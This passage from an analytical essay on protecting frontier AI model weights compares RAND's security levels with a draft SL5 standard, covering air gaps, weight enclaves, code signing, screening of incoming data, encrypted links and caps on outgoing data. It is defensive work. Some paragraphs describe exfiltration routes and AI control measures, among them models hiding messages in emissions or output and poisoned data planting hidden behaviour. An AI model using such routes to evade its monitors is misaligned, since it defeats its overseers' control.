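| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 2 | 4 | 5 | Blocks their use from a distance |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 2 | 2 | 4 | This is the attack on the gap itself |
| Tampering with services and equipment the organisation uses | 4 | 5 | 5 | Little, if the equipment ends up inside |
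| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 3 | 3 | 4 | None |
| Bribes and cooperation | 4 | 4 | 5 | None, if the person works inside |
| Candidate placement (getting a spy hired) | 1 | 3 | 5 | None, if the spy works inside |

In the table, a standard state operation scores 5 for exploiting individual zero-days and 2 for crossing an air gap, while a top-priority operation scores 5 and 4. An air gap therefore seems to help a good deal against the routine operations of top states, but only a little against their top-priority ones. Surprisingly, RAND requires complete isolation only at SL5, the level meant for those top-priority operations.

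The comparison is rough because the rows describe different steps of a theft, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the benefit of an air gap. An attacker who has crossed the gap still has to run code inside and get the data out. But the pattern suggests that an air gap may still be good value for developers who can't afford SL5, and that those with the budget for SL5 shouldn't expect the gap to provide most of their protection.

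Attackers have got malware across air gaps, mostly on USB drives. They can also get the defenders to open the gap. RAND described an attacker who breaks a critical service, hoping that staff in a hurry to fix it will plug in a debugging device that is connected to something else. The gap withstands that attack only if staff are willing to leave the service broken rather than connect such a device.

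RAND's analysis assumes that the thief is a foreign state and mostly sets aside domestic intelligence services. RAND warned that organisations would have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. Such a service may be able to enter the building legally, which an air gap would not prevent.

Network isolation can be necessary even though attackers have other ways to reach the weights. Those other routes explain why RAND also calls for armed guards, supervised access and limits on suppliers, and why a site that meets only the isolation requirement falls far short of SL5.

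### Where RAND's experts disagreed

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

Both groups would reject RAND's conclusion, but for different reasons. Anyone who thinks SL3 is enough has to believe that states hold fewer usable flaws than RAND supposed, or that ordinary layers of defense resist those flaws better. This group can still consider air gaps useful but optional, since SL3 offers an isolated network as one option. Those who think nothing works against OC5 can accept all three premises about states and software but deny that isolating the network would protect the weights.

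RAND didn't report how many experts held either view, or their reasons. On the evidence it published, the first view looks harder to defend, because SL3 requires two independent layers and a state with dozens of zero-days has a good chance of breaking both. The second view is harder to dispute because nobody has a full SL5 site to test. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility or security plan could allow full use of frontier AI systems while defending them against top-priority operations by the most capable states.

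If the second group is right, an air-gapped site will probably fail against the attacker who matters most. It would still protect the weights from many lesser operations and raise the cost of a top-priority one. Thiergart ended her talk with this more modest hope, that defenders could at least make attacks a lot more expensive. A developer who accepts this view should not spend everything on the site, but should also put money into limiting the harm after a theft, which RAND mentioned but left out of its scope.

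At these levels, the experts disagreed most about measures they expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture, which probably include isolation. They disputed the benefits of these measures as well as the drawbacks, and 14 of the 32 worked at companies that would face those drawbacks. The government specialists may have been more favourable, since they are used to working under such rules. RAND didn't break the opinions down by employer, so readers can't tell whether the sceptics had seen different evidence or just worked at companies that the measures would hurt.

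RAND reported overwhelming agreement on confidential computing and the need for modern, well-built security infrastructure, but not on isolation. It also found more agreement about which measures belonged on each list than about which contributed most to security. The interviews support building everything on the SL5 list, but they give a developer with a limited budget very little evidence about how secure its weights would be if it built everything except the air gap.

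### Whether labs would accept it

Even if isolation is necessary, labs may refuse it. They would have to give up remote access, ordinary cloud services and much of the software their staff rely on, while their rivals kept all of it. Under that pressure, a lab might build something weaker, such as a network with a short list of approved connections, and describe it as equivalent. RAND's own exception for "production-critical" connections to a "completely isolated" network could be a first step toward this. Real isolation could also slow a lab so much that it lost its lead to one with weaker security.

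This objection casts doubt on whether to expect isolation, but it doesn't rebut RAND's argument for it. Isolation could be both necessary and unacceptable, in which case the honest response is to admit that the weights are exposed to the most capable states rather than call a weaker network SL5. The objection does give assessors a good reason to ask exactly what is connected to what, because a weaker network could also be described as "isolated".

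Supporters of SL5 seem to agree with much of the sceptics' forecast. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were only finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps doing some SL4 work. Nevo argued that companies will underinvest in security if left alone, because they bear only part of the harm when someone steals or sabotages their models, and because companies that spend heavily on security fall behind competitors that don't. As evidence, Nevo pointed to Google DeepMind's plan at the time, which called for only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

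The main dispute is whether outsiders can change companies' incentives. Thiergart suggested giving cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations to companies that reach a certain security level. Nevo left open whether governments should eventually require adoption, reward it or leave it voluntary. Nobody has tried these measures at the scale SL5 would need, so the sceptics may be right.

### What isolation costs in research

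Thiergart argued that several habits of secret government work wouldn't suit AI companies. Strict compartmentalization, where staff know only what their own task requires, would reduce productivity too much. Security clearances take too long. Many technical staff are not US citizens, and the companies can't replace them. Leading engineers also don't want to move to the desert to live beside a data centre.

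That last problem applies directly to RAND's rule that people work with the isolated system locally and in person. The SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues eases the problem, since staff could work at a distant facility on the same isolated network. But the standard also puts internal use of the model inside the air gap, so isolation could affect almost everyone at the company. This makes the complaint about lost productivity much more serious for the standard than for RAND's document.

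Nobody has measured how much isolation slows research, but a simple example shows what a lab would need to know. Suppose a lab is 12 months ahead of its rival, and a successful theft would wipe out the whole lead. If isolation slows research by 10 percent for two years, the lab loses 2.4 months. Isolation is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft over those two years by at least 20 percentage points (2.4 divided by 12). If it slows research by 30 percent, it would have to lower the chance by 60 points, which looks optimistic given RAND's scores for OC5.

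This calculation counts only the lab's lead and leaves out everyone a thief might harm with the model. Nevo argues that the lab's incentives will lead it to leave them out too. A government making the same calculation would accept a larger slowdown than the lab would, and both could be reasoning correctly.

### Preparing the option in advance

Thiergart and colleagues answer these objections by saying that labs don't have to isolate anything yet, as long as they could do it within six months of deciding to. To make that possible, somebody has to identify the slow parts and start on them years ahead. RAND similarly advised organisations that need to climb several levels quickly to begin the slow measures of the higher levels while still working on the lower ones.

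The longer a lab takes to isolate a model, the more likely the weights are to be stolen first. Suppose a model becomes valuable enough that a top state has a 10 percent chance of stealing it each year until the lab isolates it. The chance of theft before isolation is 41 percent if the lab starts from nothing and needs five years, but about 5 percent if it has prepared and needs six months. Preparation also suits people who doubt that isolation is necessary, since a lab can prepare without ever isolating the model.

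But these figures make the option look stronger than it is, because they are based on the assumption that the attacker starts when the model becomes valuable and has to stop when the lab disconnects. An OC5 operation has access that it built up over decades, and it may have copied an early version of the model before anyone decided to isolate it. It may also have left malicious code or a recruited employee inside, and if the lab moves its old machines and staff onto the isolated network, it moves these as well. Activation in six months is therefore most convincing if the lab fills the new site with new equipment, checks it as though the old network were already compromised, and trains its next important model there from the beginning.

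The lab also has to decide in time. It would have to accept a serious loss of productivity, probably in the middle of a race, because of a threat it may not be able to detect. The option of an air gap gives no protection if labs are unwilling to use it, so the Task Force's plan would be stronger if labs agreed beforehand on what would trigger the decision.

Nevo's proposal gives the US government a much larger part in the preparation, through a national effort led from the White House over two to three years. The effort would cover hardware, software, personnel, facilities and shared services such as counterintelligence. Some of this work would reduce the need for air gaps. Formal verification (mathematical proof that a program does what its designers intended) and tools for rewriting insecure software would reduce the exposure that a connection creates, and better protection against tampering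 would make sealed devices more practical.

Nevo proposes three stages for the facilities. The government would first study whether it could convert existing sites or would have to build new ones. It would then fund small pilot sites, which could also house a model in an emergency if its importance became clear only after training. Finally, it would build full-scale SL5 data centres with industry, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as they run the US Department of Energy's national laboratories.

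A publicly funded site deals with the adoption problem better than a voluntary standard does, because a company that can't justify the cost alone could use it. Nevo also argues that building the tools doesn't by itself slow AI progress, since nobody has to use them yet. That is fair about research speed, but tens of billions is a lot to spend on something that may never be used. A site shared by several companies would also be a more valuable target than any of them had been separately.

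The pilot sites would run trained models but would not do pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. This would make them cheaper and quicker to build, but they would test only the kind of work for which RAND thought sealed devices could replace the air gap, not the training that it expected to need one. Thiergart listed as an open question whether labs could run models at all at SL5, and a pilot site could help answer it. Testing whether a leading lab could train a model in isolation without falling behind would require the full-scale site.

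## Drawing the boundaries and controlling what crosses them

RAND would let a few dozen engineers run almost any code on the raw weights, as long as they worked on an isolated network. Thiergart and colleagues don't allow this anywhere. They draw two boundaries, one inside the other. The outer one surrounds the SL5 Network, which has no connection to outside networks and holds the systems a lab needs to develop, train and use its covered models. Inside it are one or more Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights and run only code that the lab has tested and signed. Researchers can try out new code between the two boundaries, where no weights are kept.

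A designer can use the SL5 standard as a procedure by sorting the lab's systems into groups, putting a boundary around each group, and then deciding what may cross each boundary and how. The sorting has to come first because it determines how much floor space needs the kind of construction used for intelligence work, which is hard to add later.

### Sorting the systems

Two controls govern the sorting. SC-7, on boundary protection, prohibits external connections to the SL5 Network. SC-7(21), on isolating parts of a system, reserves the Weight Enclaves for work that needs direct access to the weights, such as training, inference (running the trained model), fine-tuning and interpretability research. Together they give a designer two questions to ask about each system:

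1. Does it need direct access to a covered model's weights? If so, it belongs in a Weight Enclave.
2. If not, does it need network access to other protected information, such as the model's answers or the lab's research code? If so, it belongs in the wider SL5 Network. Otherwise it stays outside both.

Thiergart and colleagues define protected information as "covered models and secrets" in their rules for buildings, but the list in their threat model is longer and includes research, software and the models' inputs and outputs. The longer list is the safer guide here because a thief with enough of a model's outputs can train an imitation.

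| System | Needs the weights? | Place | What crosses the enclave boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Yes | Weight Enclave | Signed code and training data go in, progress measurements come out |
| Servers that run the model for staff | Yes | Weight Enclave | Requests go in, answers come out |
| Interpretability tools | Yes | Weight Enclave | Signed analysis code goes in, summarised results come out |
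| Experiments that the model designs | Usually not | Confined machines in the wider SL5 Network | Plans and code come out, results go in |
| Researcher's office terminal | No | Wider SL5 Network | Requests go in, answers come out |
| Payroll and the public website | No | Outside both | Nothing |

Training is the easiest case, but the systems around the training cluster still have to be placed inside or outside the enclave. A checkpoint, the copy of a model that the cluster saves partway through training, is a set of weights, so checkpoint storage belongs inside. The training data store doesn't need the weights and can sit in the wider network. It can send any amount of data into the enclave, because the hardware limit applies only to data leaving the enclave.

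Some systems are harder to place. A program that scores millions of the model's answers doesn't need the weights, so under SC-7(21) it belongs outside the enclave. But sending it all those answers could use up the outbound limit, which is why Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving systems with high data volumes inside. They also want enclaves to contain as little software as possible, so a sensible compromise is to move such a program inside only if the lab can review all of its code.

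Servers that run the model for staff go in the enclave, and staff reach them through an API. SC-7 states that the SL5 Network contains no publicly accessible components, so a lab that wants to sell access to a covered model would have to serve it from somewhere else. Version 0.1 does not include a design for that.

Interpretability researchers would notice the change most. They often look at some of a model's internal values and then decide what to look at next, but Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding inside enclaves. A researcher would instead write the analysis outside, try it on a less sensitive model, get it tested and signed, send it in and wait for the results. If each approval takes one working day, a 30-step investigation takes six weeks. The lab could approve a general tool once and let researchers choose the settings, such as which layer of the model to examine.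 But the more a tool can do, the harder it is to show that nobody can use it to copy the weights piece by piece.

A main reason for having a wider network is to let the covered model design and run experiments. The model writes an experiment inside its enclave, and the code runs outside it, in physical or virtual machines with few privileges. The code doesn't have to pass full human review first. To reduce the data leaving the enclave, the covered model can send out only a high-level plan and have less capable models in the wider network write the code.

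This works for experiments on smaller models or on software. An experiment that changes or examines the covered model itself needs the weights, so its code must first be tested and signed, like everyone else's. A lab trying to automate its research may care most about those experiments. An experiment might also train a new model that turns out to be capable enough to need SL5 protection, and its weights would already exist outside any enclave. Version 0.1 has no rule for this. A lab could estimate the new model's likely capability before training and start doubtful runs inside an enclave.

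The office terminal doesn't need the weights, but it displays answers and research code, so it belongs in the SL5 Network. Thiergart and colleagues say the network can include remote offices, such as one in San Francisco. The terminal has to be in a hardened room there, and the researcher needs a separate computer outside the room for email and the web.

The rules on who may enter that room are a bigger problem. Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five grades of vetting. Only people with the highest grade, which they describe as meant for custodians of the weights, may be in the room without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Taken literally, these rules mean that every researcher who uses a terminal needs a custodian's clearance or an escort for the whole working day. This may be an oversight, since the same rule covers rooms that hold terminals and rooms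 that hold the weights. A lab should settle this before deciding how many people will work in these rooms.

### Where the walls go

The extent of the network determines the physical boundaries, since the whole SL5 Network operates inside hardened Red Zones. Areas with no network path to protected information are Black Zones. Both can be in the same building, so a lab can put its reception and ordinary offices next to a Red Zone as long as no cable connects their networks.

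Thiergart and colleagues base Red Zones on an "applicable subset" of ICD 705, the US rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. A lab concerned only with theft of the weights and encryption keys would need a different subset from one that also fears sabotage, models acting on their own or the theft of research ideas. Thiergart and colleagues don't list which rules go with which concern, and they think AI data centres may eventually need their own version of ICD 705.

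The value of soundproofing depends on what a lab is protecting. It does little to prevent the theft of weights, because terabytes of data are too much to read aloud. But a listener can pick up some research ideas from a brief conversation, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. They add that a glimpse of a screen can also be enough, which is a good reason to avoid windows. The standard's summary of the building rules includes both measures for every Red Zone, so a lab that protects only weights may not be able to save money by omitting them.

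The main physical requirements are:

- The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. Pipes, ducts and cables must not leave a gap in it.
- There are no windows, unless a safety code requires them. Those must stay shut and block light and radio signals.
- Shielding keeps radio emissions inside, and separate power conditioning stops an outsider from learning about the computation from changes in the power supply.
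- All equipment uses cables. The lab removes or disables wireless parts and bans cameras, microphones and video conferencing.
- Sensors cover every entrance and detect movement inside.

Guards have 5 minutes to respond to an alarm if sensitive material is out in the open, or 15 if it is locked in approved containers. A running server can't go into a safe, so a data hall presumably needs the 5-minute response. A remote site would therefore need its own guards nearby.

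Enclave systems that process covered models also need shielded racks. The specification calls for 100 decibels of attenuation between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, which reduces a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues worry that spies could pick up a machine's emissions with antennas, and that the models might learn to send messages by varying those emissions. They haven't decided whether the racks need to meet the full specification or a weaker one.

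They also leave open whether an enclave needs its own racks, its own room or its own building. This makes planning difficult, because a building can't be moved later the way a rack can. RAND's SL4 rules prohibit devices with access to the weights from sharing a room with untrusted devices. Machines in the wider SL5 Network may run AI-written code that nobody has fully reviewed, so it seems reasonable to treat them as untrusted and give the enclave at least its own room. A separate building would also let the lab keep the enclave's power and cooling separate. How far distributed Red Zones may share such services is another open question.

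### Code entering an enclave

Developers write and test a program in the wider network. Authorised staff then sign it, attaching a cryptographic code that anyone with the matching key can use to check that the program hasn't been altered since. The lab sends the signed program across the enclave boundary, and the accelerators check the signature again before running it. Thiergart and colleagues apply this to everything that runs on the accelerators, down to the small programs for individual mathematical operations.

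From SL4 upwards, RAND also allows only trusted applications to run on devices with access to the weights. But an approved application that runs scripts would still let an engineer do almost anything with the weights. The ban on interactive coding in enclaves closes this gap but causes the delays described above.

A signature shows who approved a program and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the program is harmless. The protection therefore depends on testing, where the standard is least detailed. Thiergart and colleagues ask for testing suited to an attack by a state and refer to another control for the specifics. Their guidance for that control mostly covers hardware: detecting counterfeits, verifying where components came from, examining settings and inspecting equipment. They leave the depth of software review to the lab.

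Anyone who controls the key that signs enclave code can run code next to the weights without finding a software flaw. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorise the privileged actions that a lab designates, and at least one weight custodian to be involved in any operation on the weights. They suggest splitting keys so that neither person can act alone. They don't say whether signing enclave code counts as a privileged action, but a lab would be wise to designate it as one.

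It would also help to delay changes to the code that handles the weights. At SL4, RAND suggests waiting at least 24 hours after a change is proposed before it takes effect. That would prevent an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers from proposing and approving a malicious change overnight, before anyone notices. The lab could apply the same delay to all enclave code or only to new tools, depending on how much extra waiting its researchers can tolerate.

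If the lab uses AI to review code, attackers may write code meant to fool the reviewer. Thiergart and colleagues cite this risk as one reason for screening what comes in from outside.

### Data from outside

A lab needs a steady supply of outside data, including training text, test questions, software and images. Thiergart and colleagues want all of it to arrive in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools there check it for content meant to compromise a model, such as poisoned training data that can plant hidden behaviour, or prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Data that passes can move inside, and the rest goes into quarantine, where people decide whether to clear or reject it.

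The lab sets the detection thresholds itself, with stricter ones for riskier material such as training data and infrastructure code. It also decides whether people review everything in quarantine or only a sample. It would probably choose a sample, because reviewing everything could take too long. RAND cited a rumour that GPT-4's training data came to more than 10 terabytes. As a hypothetical example, 10 terabytes would hold 2 billion documents of 5 kilobytes each. If the tools flagged one in a thousand and a reviewer spent one minute on each, the review would take one person about 17 working years.

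(The standard is inconsistent about human review. Its overview says data stays in staging until it has completed both automated detection and human review, but the detailed controls send only flagged or ambiguous data to people. The detailed version is the only one a lab could follow at this scale.)

Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available defences are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", and they treat reliable detection as an open research problem. They ask labs to invest in it and to record which version of the detector screened which data, so that they can screen old data again when the tools improve. But if a lab finds poisoned data only after training a model on it, the lab still has to decide whether to keep using the model.

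This makes the staging area much less reliable than the other barriers. It stops careless transfers and known attacks, but designers should assume that some hostile content will get in. The inner boundary then matters more, because it limits how much data a poisoned model in an enclave can send out.

The standard also doesn't explain how approved data physically gets from staging into a network with no external connections. There are two obvious ways:

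- *Staff carry it in on disks.* No cable is necessary, but malware has crossed air gaps on portable drives before, and a disk that goes back out can carry data with it. The lab could keep every disk inside once it has arrived.
- *A data diode sends it in.* This is a link whose hardware passes data in only one direction. It is faster and gives an intruder no return path, but it is still a cable to a less trusted system.

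RAND's design for secure inference data centres relies on data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. The SL5 standard's ban on external connections has no stated exception for one-way links, so a lab that wants one should get an assessor's agreement first. Neither the diodes nor the ban makes the content itself safer.

### Outputs and physical media

An enclave's main outputs are the model's answers and results from training or analysis. A hardware limit caps how much data can leave in a given time, however well an attacker hides it. Thiergart and colleagues suggest leaving room for useful work within that limit by combining results before sending them, extracting only the information someone needs, or removing the model's "thinking" (the working it writes before it answers).

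Some of the thinking that is removed may show that the model is trying to do something it shouldn't, so a lab that wants to check it has to run the monitoring inside the enclave. Encryption also makes monitoring harder. Data is supposed to leave the accelerator already encrypted, so that a compromised host computer can't read it. But Thiergart and colleagues also want the lab to look for hidden messages in outgoing traffic, which requires decrypting it. The inspection equipment would need its own keys, making it another valuable target. The hardware limit works without reading the traffic.

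Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. This includes a full copy of the weights, if the lab wants to run the model in a second enclave. Thiergart and colleagues ask for "appropriate physical safeguards" during the journey but don't describe them.

RAND's rules are much stricter here, because they let the weights leave the isolated network only inside a sealed device. The SL5 standard would let a courier carry the entire model across the country on an encrypted drive. The two differ partly because nobody yet sells the kind of sealed device RAND requires.

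The encryption on that drive has to hold for as long as the model is worth stealing, because a thief who copies the drive can keep the copy for years and wait for someone to leak the key. A careful lab would require two-person approval for each journey, send the key separately and only after the drive has arrived safely, and destroy the drive afterwards. The text does not specify these precautions, although its general rule on two-person approval would cover the first.

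Version 0.1 caps the data leaving an enclave but sets no limit comparable to RAND's 50 gigabytes a month on data leaving the SL5 Network for the outside world. This may be because existing government baselines already have rules on portable media. The wider network holds both research code and stored answers, so a lab that worries about losing them needs to set its own limit.

### Links between sites

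The SL5 Network can join sites in different cities. At each site's boundary, the lab installs inline encryptors, dedicated devices that encrypt everything going out and decrypt everything coming in. The encryptors must meet at least level 3 of four under FIPS 140-3. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two in series, from different manufacturers, in line with the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two".

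Data leaving a site therefore gets two layers of encryption, and an attacker who can break one product still has to break the other. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of knowing a usable flaw in each product, and the flaws are independent, the chance of knowing one in both is 1 percent. But two manufacturers may use the same chip or encryption software, and a single flaw in it could defeat both layers. The standard requires only different manufacturers, so the lab should also check whether the products share chips or software.

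The encryptors also need to fail closed, meaning that the link stops working if any of them fails. This is safer than sending data unprotected, but it causes outages. Each end of a link needs a matching pair, so a link has four devices. If each works 99.9 percent of the time and they fail independently, the link is down for about 35 hours a year. One of the standard's open questions is how to add spare devices without weakening the protection.

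Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether anyone can adequately secure a long-distance link against a state, even with several encryptors in series, or whether level 3 equipment is good enough. The US government has stronger encryptors, known as Type 1, but a company can get them only through government work or cooperation.

If long-distance links turn out to be unsafe, the SL5 Network shrinks to a single site. The San Francisco terminal has to be removed, and researchers have to work at the data centre, which Thiergart has said leading engineers don't want to do. To prepare for this possibility, a designer could include enough office space at the main site for everyone who would have to move there.

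Another rule makes remote work uncertain even if the encryptors are good enough. All enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone must travel through a protected distribution system, which means cables in hardened, alarmed pipes. The US rules for rooms that handle classified information require this only for unencrypted traffic, but Thiergart and colleagues extend it to encrypted traffic. If a researcher in San Francisco queries a model in an enclave a thousand kilometres away, and the answer still counts as enclave traffic, the lab would need a thousand kilometres of alarmed pipe.

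They more likely mean that an answer becomes ordinary SL5 Network traffic once it has passed through the enclave's managed boundary, and that the alarmed pipes are for traffic that is still inside the enclave but has to pass between buildings. Their overview mentions these systems for "nearby connections", and they plainly expect people to work from remote offices. A lab should get this confirmed in writing, because the other reading rules out remote terminals altogether.

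### Two meanings of "air-gapped"

Thiergart and colleagues call the SL5 Network air-gapped even though its data may pass through a telephone company's cables. They mean that no outside network can exchange data with the machines inside. The company carries encrypted data between sites but can't read it or insert anything that the receiving site will accept.

In the stricter, physical sense, an air gap means that no cable leads out. RAND's "completely isolated network" is closer to this. RAND doesn't say whether such a network may join two sites, but it wants people to work on site because that reduces the digital attack surface, and a cable between cities increases it.

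A physical gap fails when someone plugs something in or carries something across. The gap around the SL5 Network can also fail if an attacker finds a flaw in the encryptors, because their outer side faces equipment that the lab doesn't control. An encryptor is a much smaller target than an ordinary office network, but a state that already has dozens of zero-days would have reason to look for another in the encryptors.

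The standard also calls Weight Enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks", although each has a permanent connection to the SL5 Network around it. The table compares the three.

| | SL5 Network | Weight Enclave | RAND's completely isolated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent links across the boundary | None to outside networks | Yes, for code, requests and answers | None, except perhaps for production-critical uses |
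| May join several sites | Yes, over encrypted links | No | RAND doesn't say |
| Work from another city | From any Red Zone on the network | Only through the managed boundary | Not for training or research |
| Limit on data going out | None stated | A hardware limit that the lab sets | 50 GB a month |

A Weight Enclave is closer to RAND's SL4 "protected setup", which also has a few managed connections and a hardware limit on output. The SL5 standard puts that arrangement inside a larger isolated network, the SL5 Network. An outside attacker has to get into that network before reaching the enclave's connection, but someone who already works in the network is only one boundary away from the weights.

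Both meanings of "air-gapped" are valid, but they support different claims, so an assessor who hears that a site is air-gapped should ask for a list of every cable that leaves each building and what is at the other end. The type of line also matters, though the standard doesn't specify which kind a lab should use. If the lab leases a fibre for its sole use, an attacker has to tap it physically. If it buys an ordinary data service, the carrier's routers constantly exchange traffic with the lab's outer encryptors, and an attacker anywhere could try to reach the encryptors through those routers.

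### Why an enclave stays in one place

Each Weight Enclave must be in a single facility. A lab can have several enclaves at different sites but may not connect them directly to each other over a network. This rule restricts training most, because labs may want to spread a large training run over several data centres.

Suppose a lab trains a trillion-parameter model at two sites. Each site uses different data to calculate how the weights should change, then sends the changes to the other so that both copies stay the same. At two bytes per parameter, one exchange moves about 2 terabytes in each direction, which is also the size of the full weights stored the same way. An attacker who controls the sending machines could therefore send the whole model in place of an update in the same amount of time, and no limit on data volume could block this while still allowing updates.

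Sending less data helps, but not enough. If the lab compressed each update to a hundredth of its size and exchanged updates only once a day, it would still send 7.3 terabytes a year from each site, more than three times the size of the weights.

The remaining option is to carry data between sites on physical media. A single drive can hold 2 terabytes, so the difficulty is the delay. In ordinary training, the machines exchange updates at every step, many times an hour. A daily courier would allow about 90 exchanges in a three-month run. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a daily exchange might work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, but they call this speculative. They accept that training across distant sites may be infeasible under the rule and ask for ideas.

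For now, a lab that follows the standard should plan to train each covered model at one site, with enough power and cooling for the whole run. The standard doesn't define a single facility, so it is unclear how large that site can be. The requirement for alarmed pipes between buildings suggests that an enclave could extend across a campus. If an assessor insisted on one building, the computing power that fits inside it would limit the size of the model the lab could train.

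## Setting the limit on outgoing data

Every Weight Enclave has a permanent connection to the network around it, so somebody has to decide how much data may leave. In control SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, Thiergart and colleagues require hardware that caps the outgoing rate so that copying the weights would take unacceptably long, but they don't say what the rate should be. RAND gives several figures, which aren't very consistent with each other. All of them are far too low for the amount of text a model produces when a lab uses it heavily for research.

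### Why a cap works when monitoring fails

A cap on outgoing data limits theft even when nobody notices it. If a link can carry only 10 gigabytes a year, a thief who controls every machine in the enclave still gets at most 10 gigabytes a year through it. Most defences against data theft depend on detection, and a capable attacker who knows what the monitoring software looks for can make stolen data resemble ordinary traffic. Thiergart and colleagues therefore treat the cap as the hard limit and monitoring as an addition to it. The additions they list include bandwidth accounting, analysis of traffic patterns and searches for steganography (data hidden inside innocent-looking messages).

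Model weights are very large files, so a company might be able to set a limit on outgoing data that lets it keep serving customers but is too low for the weights to get out, even if an attacker has completely taken over its servers. Such a limit would be useless for most secrets, because they are small. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2024) contrasts weights with smaller secrets such as dissidents' emails and source code.

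Greenblatt presented this as a possibility, and SC-7(10) depends on the same condition, that covered models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". Thiergart and colleagues say that a lab needs "alternative controls" if its models aren't, but they don't name any. So a designer has to check that the condition holds for their lab before relying on the cap.

The lab also has to choose how high to set the cap. Thiergart and colleagues want it to make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", given the model's size and the lab's threat model. The standard lists the specific thresholds under *Open Questions*. For now, two labs could set caps a hundredfold apart and both claim to meet the control, provided each had written down a time scale it found acceptable.

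### How long a copy takes

A link that carries R bytes a second carries R × t bytes in t seconds. The theft is complete when that equals the amount of data the thief needs, so:

time to copy = effective size of the weights / total outbound rate

This is the shortest possible time because it assumes the thief uses the whole capacity from the first day and leaves none for the lab.

The total outbound rate is easy to underestimate. RAND's SL4 cap, for example 5 percent of the weights' size per year, applies separately to each protected setup, and a company may have several, each with its own copy. A thief who got into ten of them could take a different 5 percent from each and collect half the model in a year. The SL5 standard has the same gap, because it allows several enclaves and doesn't specify that they share a limit. A careful lab would set one limit for the model and divide it among the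 enclaves that hold copies.

The hardware limit also doesn't cover the encrypted drives that carry larger transfers, so the lab has to count those separately.

### How much a thief needs

The *effective* size is the smallest amount of data that would give a thief a useful model. RAND gives two reasons why it is smaller than the file:

- Models still perform decently when each weight is stored in only 4 bits. A thief can copy just those 4 bits even if the lab uses 16.
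- Many models are mixtures of experts, in which only some parts of the network work on any given piece of text. RAND thinks a portion of such a model, for example 25 percent, might already provide dangerous capabilities.

RAND expects people to find more savings of this kind, and advises designers to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size, and preferably less.

A factor of ten looks too low as a general rule. If a lab stores its weights in 16 bits, the 4-bit copy is a quarter of the file, and a quarter of that is one sixteenth. RAND's own two examples together therefore exceed the tenfold discount and leave no buffer for later discoveries. At least one has been made since. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) reports compressing a small model about 16-fold with little loss, and its results suggest that larger models may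 compress further.

The discount also depends on how the lab stores the model. If the weights are already 4-bit, quantization can't shrink them another fourfold. It would be clearer to start from the number of weights, allow half a byte or less for each, and then reduce the total for partial copies. The calculations below use RAND's tenfold discount because it is the published figure, so their time estimates are probably too long.

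RAND also said it is unclear whether a very small part of the weights, such as 1 percent, is useful to anyone. It warned that the approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous, since a small enough model could leave through almost any useful connection.

### Checking RAND's numbers

RAND gives three figures for the SL3 server on which approved staff can run their own code. A 1-terabyte (1,000 GB) model is a convenient size for testing these figures, since RAND says some frontier models are already that large.

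RAND gives 400 kilobytes an hour as an example of a server limit. That is 3.5 GB a year, or 0.35 percent of the model, below the overall cap of 1 percent a year that RAND suggests.

RAND also says that a researcher can't read more than about 100 bits a second. The server limit of 400 kilobytes an hour is about 890 bits a second, enough for nearly nine people to read continuously at full speed.

RAND's monthly allowance is much looser. Each approved researcher could receive 1 GB of output a month, and RAND suggests a hard limit of, for example, 50 accounts. Fifty researchers could together take out 600 GB a year, which is 60 percent of the model and 60 times the 1 percent cap. The example server would release only about 290 MB a month, less than a single researcher's allowance.

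RAND argued that the allowance is safe because copying the weights would take too long, even if several researchers used their full quotas for it. With a tenfold reduction in the data required, a thief needs 100 GB. The argument holds for one dishonest researcher, who would take more than eight years to copy that much. But an attacker who controls all 50 accounts, perhaps through a flaw in the server that issues the quotas, would need two months. RAND allows 100 people this kind of access elsewhere in the same benchmark, and if each had a quota, the time would fall to one month.

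The table applies the formula to each of RAND's figures.

| Limit, for a 1 TB model | Output per year | Time to copy 1 TB | Time to copy an effective 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour (SL3 example) | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 29 years |
| 1 percent a year (SL3 example) | 10 GB | 100 years | 10 years |
| 5 percent a year (SL4 example) | 50 GB | 20 years | 2 years |
| 50 accounts with 1 GB a month each (SL3 example) | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |
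| 50 GB a month from the isolated network (SL5 limit) | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |

In the last row, the strictest level allows 12 times as much data out as the example for the level below. The two rules don't contradict each other, because RAND's SL4 cap covers only continuous connections, while the 50 GB also includes disks and paper. But the 50 GB limit stays the same however small the model is, and for any model under 12 TB it allows out more than 5 percent of the model's size a year. Someone who could corrupt or deceive the people who approve removals could take an effective copy of a 1 TB model out on ten disks, each within RAND's size limit. For a model of that size, a designer should set a working limit far below 50 GB.

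The 1 GB allowance could be much smaller too. Under the 1 percent cap, each of 50 researchers would get about 17 megabytes a month. At RAND's reading speed, someone who spent every working hour reading would get through about 8 megabytes of text in that time. A strict cap therefore allows enough data for reading, but it becomes a problem when researchers want images, recordings of a model's internal values or other data for a computer to process.

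### Choosing a number

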